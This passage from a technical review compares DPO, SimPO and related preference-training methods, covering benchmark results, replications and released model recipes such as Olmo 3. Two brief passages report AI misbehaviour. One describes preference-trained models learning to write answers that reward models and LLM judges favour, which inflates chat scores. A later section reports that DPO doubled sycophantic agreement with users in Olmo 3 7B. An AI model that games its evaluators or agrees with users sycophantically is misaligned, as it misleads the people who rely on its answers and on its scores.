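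Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and good data make the choice of algorithm matter less. The raw win rates support this, since SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 2.6 points to zero. But its length-controlled lead grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points, because its responses were 11% shorter than DPO's and the correction raised its relative score to account for that. So whether the choice of algorithm came to matter less depends on how much one trusts the length correction. On Arena-Hard, DPO, R-DPO, IPO and SimPO all scored between 35.1 and 36.6, with IPO first by 0.1 points.

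### Gemma-2-9B-SimPO and the human votes

Their highest-scoring model started from Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They again sampled responses from the starting model and labelled them with ArmoRM. The table compares the results with some well-known models on AlpacaEval 2's leaderboard:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it, SimPO | 72.4 |
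| Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 44.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 40.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 |

The SimPO models' scores don't measure general quality. They put a 9B model far above GPT-4 Turbo and an 8B Llama model above the 70B model of the same generation, and neither is plausibly the better model overall. The DPO models' scores are inflated in the same way, with Gemma 13 points above GPT-4 Turbo and the small Llama 6 points above the large one. The likely cause is preference training in general, which teaches a model to write answers that reward models and LLM judges score highly. SimPO gains somewhat more from this than DPO does.

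Meng and colleagues had developed the model using only automated scores, so they submitted it to Chatbot Arena to see whether people would also rate it highly. On 16 September 2024 it ranked 25th, the highest of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 36th. People therefore preferred the trained model to the original, and the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was at least partly real. But the benchmark greatly exaggerated how close the model had come to the best chatbots.

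The votes don't show whether people prefer SimPO to DPO, because Meng and colleagues submitted only the SimPO model. On Arena-Hard the two scored almost the same, with 59.1 for SimPO and 58.9 for DPO. SimPO scored 58.3, slightly below DPO, at each of the two other learning rates the team tried.

### Losses that the chat scores miss

Meng and colleagues also ran their models on six standard tests with known answers, covering general knowledge, science, common sense, truthfulness, ambiguous pronouns and school maths. The maths test, GSM8K, shows the largest losses:

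| Setting | GSM8K: SFT | DPO | SimPO | Average of six tests: SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 59.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 65.3 |

In Llama-3-Instruct, DPO and SimPO both reduced the model's maths score by more than a quarter while sharply raising its chat scores. In Llama-3-Base, SimPO reduced the maths score about twice as much as DPO did, and in Mistral-Instruct only SimPO reduced it noticeably. Better labels from ArmoRM helped only a little, with Llama-3-Instruct maths scores of 54.5 for DPO and 55.7 for SimPO.

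The averages don't show this because other scores rose. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Llama-3-Base model improved from 45.3 to 53.5 with DPO and to 59.5 with SimPO. DPO and SimPO never differ by more than 0.6 points on the six-test average, so SimPO's advantage is specific to chat benchmarks.

The other losses would also rank differently on these tests. KTO has the highest average in Mistral-Base, at 63.4, and raised the maths score to 38.5, though it trails DPO on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO has the highest average in Llama-3-Base and raised the maths score to 50.0, but it is almost 10 points behind SimPO on AlpacaEval 2.

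Meng and colleagues don't know why maths suffers. They suggest the cause could be the training data, the settings or a mismatch in the chat format used for the test. They also mention likelihood displacement, a particular risk in maths because a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single token. Gemma-2-9B-it kept its maths score after both DPO and SimPO, so the damage isn't inevitable.

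The gains can be much smaller on other tests. Yang and colleagues ran IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions. Under strict scoring, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.4% before preference training, 34.0% after DPO and 33.8% after SimPO. In the same study, training with either loss nearly doubled the model's AlpacaEval 2 score.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tests how reliably models follow a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. When both methods started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, DPO beat SimPO on four of five measures and tied on the fifth. Its largest lead, 38 points (66.7 against 28.4), is too big to be noise in the test, but SimPO's settings may have suited this data badly.

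Neither chat benchmark measures safety. Meng and colleagues caution that they did not design SimPO with safety or honesty in mind, and that UltraFeedback is mainly about helpfulness.

### Repeats by other groups

Some published tables copy the original scores, though they look like independent repeats. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), for example, takes most of the scores in its main comparison from the SimPO paper and adds its own method. The table below contains only scores that groups report from their own experiments, next to the original scores.

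| Starting model | Study | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| | *AlphaPO* | 22.0 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| | *AlphaPO* | 39.2 | 42.1 | 34.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | Meng and colleagues | 48.2 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
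| | *AlphaPO* | 47.2 | 51.7 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| | Yang and colleagues | 25.1 | 25.9 | 28.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | Meng and colleagues | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| | Qu and colleagues | 19.2 | 19.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qu and colleagues | 17.2 | 16.8 | – | – |

*AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes another loss, comes closest to the original results. In its results, SimPO leads DPO by 2.9 to 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but DPO is slightly ahead on Arena-Hard in Llama-3-Instruct. One of the Arena-Hard figures must be a misprint, because DPO's score with ArmoRM labels is 33.4 but the interval printed next to it is 35.5 to 38.0. If the interval is right, DPO was level with SimPO or slightly ahead with those labels.

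Qu and colleagues followed the Base recipe with the same two public data sets. Their SFT and DPO models scored about a point higher than the original ones, but their SimPO model scored 2.3 points lower, which cut SimPO's lead over DPO from 3.8 points to 0.5. With Qwen3-8B, a newer base model from Alibaba, DPO led SimPO by 0.4 points on the length-controlled win rate and 2.2 on the raw one.

Scores for other losses differed even more between the two studies. ORPO fell from 12.2 in the original Llama-3-Base results to 6.4, slightly below the SFT model, and IPO fell from 14.4 to 8.6. Two groups can therefore get scores almost 6 points apart with the same loss, starting model and data. That gap is nearly as large as SimPO's biggest lead over DPO in the original four settings.

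#### Scores that fell by half

Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the ArmoRM-labelled pairs that Meng and colleagues had released. Their SimPO model scored 25.9 on AlpacaEval 2, less than half of the original 53.7. The difference must come from how they ran the benchmark rather than from a failed training run, because the untrained model also scored about half its original result, 13.5 compared with 26.0. A different judge, chat format or sampling temperature could be responsible. Their Arena-Hard scores are much closer to the originals.

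SimPO's lead also shrank by more than lower scores can explain, although lower scores do narrow the gaps between models. In the original 5.5-point lead, SimPO's odds of winning were 1.25 times DPO's. If DPO wins 25.1% of comparisons, the same ratio would put SimPO at about 29.4%, a lead of more than 4 points. Yang and colleagues measured a lead of 0.8 points, and DPO was ahead by 1.1 points on the raw win rate.

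Their paper also shows how much one method's score can vary. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation, uses $\gamma = 0.25$ in all the main experiments and scores 26.6 in the main table. With the same setting, it scores 34.0 in a later test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, though the responses also differed and were 9% shorter on average. The 7-point change is much larger than the 1.6-point spread among the best methods in the main table.

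#### Changing the judge

*Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) isolates the effect of the judge better because it uses the models that Meng and colleagues released. It used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo as the Arena-Hard judge, and its scores differed significantly from the published ones. It attributes the difference to the judge and argues that GPT-4o makes fewer errors.

Yang and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1 as the judge for some of their AlpacaEval 2 tests, and in one of these they also changed the starting model. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs, so that it learned to write worse answers, and then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. These DPO models scored between 15.5 and 17.2. Ordinary DPO scored 25.1 in the main table, but with a different judge and more training pairs, so the worse starting model may not account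 for the whole drop. Their own method is a sounder comparison because it was tested with the same judge and starting models, and it scored between 24.3 and 27.6.

Most of these studies introduce a new method, and in four of them that method has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in the main comparison. The four are *AlphaPO* and the papers by Meng and colleagues (on SimPO), Yang and colleagues, and Qu and colleagues. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know their own method best and have the most reason to keep adjusting it. As a result, a loss tends to score higher in the paper that introduces it than in later papers that use it as a baseline.

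### Comparisons across many settings

A fair test would search equally hard for the best settings of each loss. Without that, an attempt to repeat a published result can fail. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) compared DPO, SimPO and their own loss on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They report that they could not reproduce SimPO's advantage and that DPO beat SimPO in every experiment.

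But they searched values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5, well below the values of at least 2 that had worked for Meng and colleagues. Suppose the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected one's. The rewards then differ by 1 when $\beta = 2$, but by only 0.005 when $\beta = 0.01$. At the smaller value, the loss gives a correctly ranked pair almost the same weight as a wrongly ranked one.

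Najafi and Fyshe also print SimPO's loss without the division by length. If their code omitted it too, they tested a version that Meng and colleagues had already found worse than DPO. For the Llama models, they trained only a small set of added weights.

Najafi and Fyshe measure win rates against the model before preference training, so a score below 50% means that training made the model worse. SimPO peaked at about 37% with the 135M model and 41% with the 360M one, so these runs are poor evidence about a well-tuned SimPO. The 135M results also contradict the claim that DPO always won, because DPO peaked at 16.3% there. They concede that SimPO's advantage may hold only for larger models or when training updates all the weights.

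*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) compares DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO more usefully, by reporting both the best result of each loss and the spread across settings. At their best, the three scored within 0.05 points of each other on average. In one set of direct comparisons, SimPO's responses won 51.1% of the time and DPO's won 47.5%.

The losses differed more in performance when they were not at their best settings. DPO's performance dropped sharply from its best model to the top quarter of its models, while SimPO and length-normalised DPO dropped less and had higher average performance across all settings. SimPO also moved the model further from the SFT model than length-normalised DPO did.

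If this holds generally, SimPO's main practical advantage over DPO is easier tuning, which comes mostly from length normalisation. The ablations described earlier support this in Mistral-Base but not in Mistral-Instruct, where length normalisation made DPO worse.

A loss that is easy to tune for chat quality can still harm other abilities. Llama 3's maths score, for example, fell at SimPO's highest learning rate.

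Tuning every loss equally takes a lot of compute, so researchers who combine several ideas usually take shortcuts. *RainbowPO* (2024) merges components from different losses into one objective with several settings. It searches greedily, adding one component at a time and tuning the settings that affect performance most. This saves many runs, but a component's apparent value can depend on when it was added, because the search doesn't cover every combination.

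*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) puts DPO, SimPO, ORPO and other losses in a common notation, which makes it easier to see that they share most of their structure. They differ mainly in how they score a response and how they turn the scores into a loss.

For a developer choosing between DPO and SimPO, the number of training runs they can do may matter more than the published rankings. With enough runs to try many settings, the two methods should perform similarly. With only a few, SimPO or length-normalised DPO is more likely to give a good chat model, provided the developer also checks maths and other abilities before keeping it.

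## What developers of released models actually use

The best-documented training recipes for released models use DPO, an offline method, in one stage and online reinforcement learning in another. This evidence is observational, because developers report what worked in one project and rarely what another method would have achieved with the same data and budget.

The online stage is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy writes several responses to a prompt whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem or a coding task with tests. The program typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. An algorithm such as GRPO then makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

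Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes running RLVR on the best DPO models. The resulting 13B model was worse at maths than an earlier development version, so the developers ran two more rounds of RLVR, one on school maths and one on competition maths. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tracks how later training changes open models, reports that the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO.

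| Model | Date | Stages after pretraining | Source of the preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Many models, ranked by an LLM judge |
| OLMo 2 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Many models, ranked by an LLM judge |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | Reinforcement learning only | None |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | A strong and a weak Qwen3 model |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | The same two models, plus judged and multi-turn pairs |
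| OffSeeker | January 2026 | SFT, DPO | Its own attempts, scored by a language model |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage | Public data |

The table over-represents developers who publish their data and omits large model families such as Llama and Qwen, so it can't show how common each method is. Most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm*.

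### The Olmo 3 recipe

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of 7B and 32B models in unusual detail. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Developers saw preference training as a way to match human tastes, and most recent reasoning models had skipped it, though Ettinger and colleagues name SmolLM3 as an exception. They used preference training to improve maths and coding.

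Ettinger and colleagues had run out of good examples for their model to imitate. When they fine-tuned a development version of the 7B Think model on responses from Qwen3 32B, all ten benchmark scores dropped and the average fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B itself averages 83.2. They suspect that the Qwen3 responses were weaker than the examples their model had already learned from.

They then used the same responses as the chosen ones and paired them with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model that averages 35.1. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9. Scores improved most in competition maths and coding, but fell from 79.7 to 75.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

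The final Think data set has 200,000 pairs. The larger model's response is always the chosen one, so no judge compares the two. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, since mistakes there may make the contrast more useful. They used this method partly because the older approach needs responses from a varied pool of models, and few open models revealed their reasoning.

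The loss is length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ by its number of tokens:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big).$$

For the worked pair, with responses of 20 and 30 tokens, length-normalized DPO would need $\beta = 2.25$ to give the margin of 0.3 that ordinary DPO gives at $\beta = 0.1$. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Tülu 3 team had found that length-normalized DPO outperforms ordinary DPO and reduces length bias.

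To see what each stage contributes, Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B Think model with and without DPO beforehand:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | LiveCodeBench (coding) | AIME 2025 (maths) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

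DPO alone did slightly better on average than RLVR alone, and the two together did best. Each row comes from a single run, so differences of a point or so mean little. The combination beat RLVR alone by only 2.2 points, and it also had an extra stage of training.

#### Pairs for the Instruct model

For the Instruct model, the team first tried to modernise OLMo 2's method. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used better models to write the responses. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks for a 7B development model trained on different preference data:

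| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's data | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Strong and weak Qwen3 models, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 49.8 |

Switching to the newer judge and models raised AlpacaEval 2 by 12 points but did not improve the average benchmark score. A developer who checked only AlpacaEval 2 would have missed this. Ettinger and colleagues think the new responses were all so good that there was too little contrast within each pair. Making the rejected responses worse helped.

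Combining judged and unjudged pairs raised the average score by another 2.8 points. About 70% of that gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9, so the case for combining them is weaker than the average suggests.

The final set has about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 from the two Qwen3 models, 125,000 judged by GPT, and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn pairs differ only in the last response, so the preference clearly applies to that response.

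Chosen responses tended to be longer in both large groups. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team dropped pairs whose lengths differed by over 100 tokens. The filtering lowered maths scores after DPO, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the model themselves. The model that gave shorter answers was also better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response.

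Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on competition maths kept improving beyond that. The team therefore tuned the size of the data set along with the learning rate.

### Delta learning and its limits

Pairing responses from a stronger model with responses from a weaker one is called delta learning, after the difference in their quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested whether even the stronger response has to be good, using DPO to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on responses from small models. When Qwen2.5 3B generated the chosen responses, the trained model averaged 0.4 points higher than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, whose chosen responses came from far stronger models. When Llama 3.2 3B generated them, school maths improved by 5.5 points, although Llama 3.2 3B is worse at school maths than the SFT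 model.

DPO extrapolates from the difference between the two responses, so the policy can move toward the stronger of the two models and go past it. Imitation is unlikely to produce this improvement, because copying a worse model should make the policy worse.

That direction also includes differences that have nothing to do with quality. Curci and colleagues consider a feature of style, such as bullet points, that appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's. If the two models write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

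$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the stronger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the weaker one 40%, the classifier is right 70% of the time from bullet points alone. More data doesn't help, since the same two models write every pair. An average over all prompts can hide the problem. If the stronger model uses more bullet points on maths prompts and fewer elsewhere, the overall difference may be zero, but the policy can still learn a separate shortcut for each kind of prompt.

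When responses come from a pool of models, each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so its stylistic habits predict the label less well. Some habits can still predict the label if the judge favours them or if better models share them.

Curci and colleagues compared sources of preference data on the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B. Training on the model's original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When they rewrote the responses with a fixed pair of models, the score instead fell by 0.1 points on average across several pairs. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data than with responses from a pair of Qwen3 models. Using responses from more than two models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

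This conflicts with Olmo 3, where pairs from two models beat OLMo 2's judged data by 2.1 points. The starting models may explain some of the difference. Olmo 3's 7B development model scored 65.5 on competition maths before DPO, while OLMo 2 1B scored 14.6 on a similar test, so the smaller model may have been less able to learn from the better reasoning in the chosen responses. Training length may matter too, since Curci and colleagues always trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, past the point where some of Olmo 3's scores had started to fall. The two studies agree on instruction-following, where Olmo 3's development model lost 4.6 points on IFEval when trained on the two-model pairs alone.

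Delta learning may also have side effects that ordinary benchmarks miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user's beliefs, more than doubled in Olmo 3 7B after DPO and stayed high after RLVR. Training on only the delta pairs produced more of it than training on only the GPT-judged pairs.

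### Choosing and cleaning the pairs

Developers without the resources to make their own pairs can use public sets. Djuhera and colleagues compared five of them, with the same DPO settings throughout, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They had first fine-tuned both models on Tülu 3's examples. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
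| Tülu 3's pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

Training on Tülu 3's preference pairs improved Llama three times as much as training on UltraFeedback, and Qwen about 1.6 times as much. Tülu 3's pairs may have had an advantage because both models had already trained on Tülu 3's examples. Identical settings may also suit some data sets better than others.

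Training on preference data from one subject can lower a model's scores on others. The code pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but its score on a set of science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1. Adding prompts on a subject doesn't reliably raise scores on that subject either. When Ettinger and colleagues added more coding prompts to Olmo 3's mixture, coding scores fell. The contrast between the two responses to a prompt matters, and responses to a coding prompt may differ mainly in something other than the code.

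Djuhera and colleagues also scored every response with a separate reward model. In all the sets except the code pairs, its scores matched the labelled preference only 70% to 80% of the time. Some mismatches must be the reward model's errors, but others come from arbitrary choices between near-identical responses. A mixture selected by reward, prompt quality and task type outperformed Tülu 3's set despite having 30% fewer pairs. Filtering by reward alone or by prompt quality alone was not enough.

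### Does each method have its own job?

The recipes suggest that developers use DPO for style and helpfulness and online training for tasks with checkable answers. Curci and colleagues give much the same reasons for DPO's continued use: it takes less compute than on-policy training, works well where no program can check the answer, and gives RLVR a better starting point than SFT alone.

Olmo 3's Instruct models show how far the results fit this description:

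| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | 32B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |

The chat scores fit this pattern well, since DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 by more than 20 points for both the 7B and 32B models, and the online stage then lowered it. The online stage also accounts for nearly all the improvement on IFEval, where a program checks the response. The maths scores don't fit, because DPO supplied about 65% of the total gain on MATH at both sizes. On the harder AIME 2025, it supplied 52% for the 7B model and 30% for the 32B model.

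Olmo 3's online stage also included prompts without checkable answers. General chat made up 20% of the prompts for the Think models and 29% for Instruct, and another language model scored those responses from 0 to 1. Ettinger and colleagues found that training on instruction-following alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores. Training on mixed prompts improved IFEval about as much without lowering AlpacaEval 2.

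They also removed the KL penalty from this stage and report that this caused no over-optimisation. That is more surprising for the chat prompts than for the prompts with checkable answers, and the variety of tasks may have helped. Training on the mixture gave lower rewards than training on a single subject, but benchmark results were as good or better.

### Research agents without online training

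*OffSeeker* trains research agents offline, although their final answers can be checked, which would suggest using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Of eight earlier systems in its comparison, six combine offline and online training, one uses only online training, and one uses only offline training.

Its developers chose DPO because of cost. They tried GRPO on an 8B model for 50 steps. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, and the run cost about $350 in search fees. Large batches of searches could also exceed the limits of outside services. They estimate that fully training two other agents, WebExplorer and DeepDive, cost over $2,900 and $4,300 in search fees, respectively.

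| Model | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| OffSeeker 8B, DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| WebExplorer 8B, online training | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, online training | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

OffSeeker averages 35.9 and WebExplorer 36.2 on the six benchmarks in the full comparison, and each leads on three. An offline recipe can therefore compete with an online one at this size. But most of OffSeeker's performance comes from supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 examples that stronger models produced, and DPO added only 2.2 points on average.

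The claim that OffSeeker rivals 30B systems trained online holds for some of them. It beats WebSailor-32B on BrowseComp-ZH by 26.6 to 25.5, but the newer WebSailor-v2 scores 44.1. Online training improved WebSailor-v2 by 10.4 points on average over the four benchmarks in the table, while DPO improved OffSeeker by 2.7. The systems differ in size and data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Online training improved DeepDive 9B by only about one point on average over its SFT version.

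The cost comparison also favors OffSeeker because it lists the search cost of offline training as zero, even though creating the data required searches. Four pairs per task and about 21,000 pairs imply at least 5,250 tasks, each with four or more attempts. If an attempt makes 11 tool calls, the average for a stronger model on similar tasks, the pairs alone took over 230,000 calls. Other developers can avoid paying for those searches by reusing the published data.

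### Why adoption is weak evidence

Developers may choose a recipe because of its cost, even when they would expect another to work better. For the 32B Think model, a sweep of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. One DPO run used at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or about $2,300 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. After the first release, they continued the model's online training for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours and $226,000. Its score on IFBench, a harder test of instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Scores were still improving when they stopped because they had run out of computing resources.

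Budgets also limit what developers test. Ettinger and colleagues chose prompts for the Think model's DPO stage from experiments with the cheaper Instruct model, and reused the 7B model's mix of reinforcement learning prompts for the 32B model. A released recipe can therefore include choices that nobody compared at full scale.

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 aren't independent evidence for DPO, because they come from the same institute and share staff, prompts and code. Olmo 3's core contributors include Ivison, Noukhovitch and Lambert, who had all previously worked on preference training. A team with working DPO code and years of experience with its settings has good reason to keep using DPO. The three recipes' main findings about the preference stage concern data and the order of training, not whether DPO beats another loss.

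None of the recipes in the table lists SimPO. The table is too short to rule out a major release trained with SimPO, and the method's absence doesn't show that developers tried it and found it worse. Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO is public, but SimPO's inventors trained it, not Google. Other examples come from research papers such as *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025), which chose SimPO because its data contained many long responses. Olmo 3 uses SimPO's division by length, the part that mattered most in the ablations, but keeps DPO's reference model.
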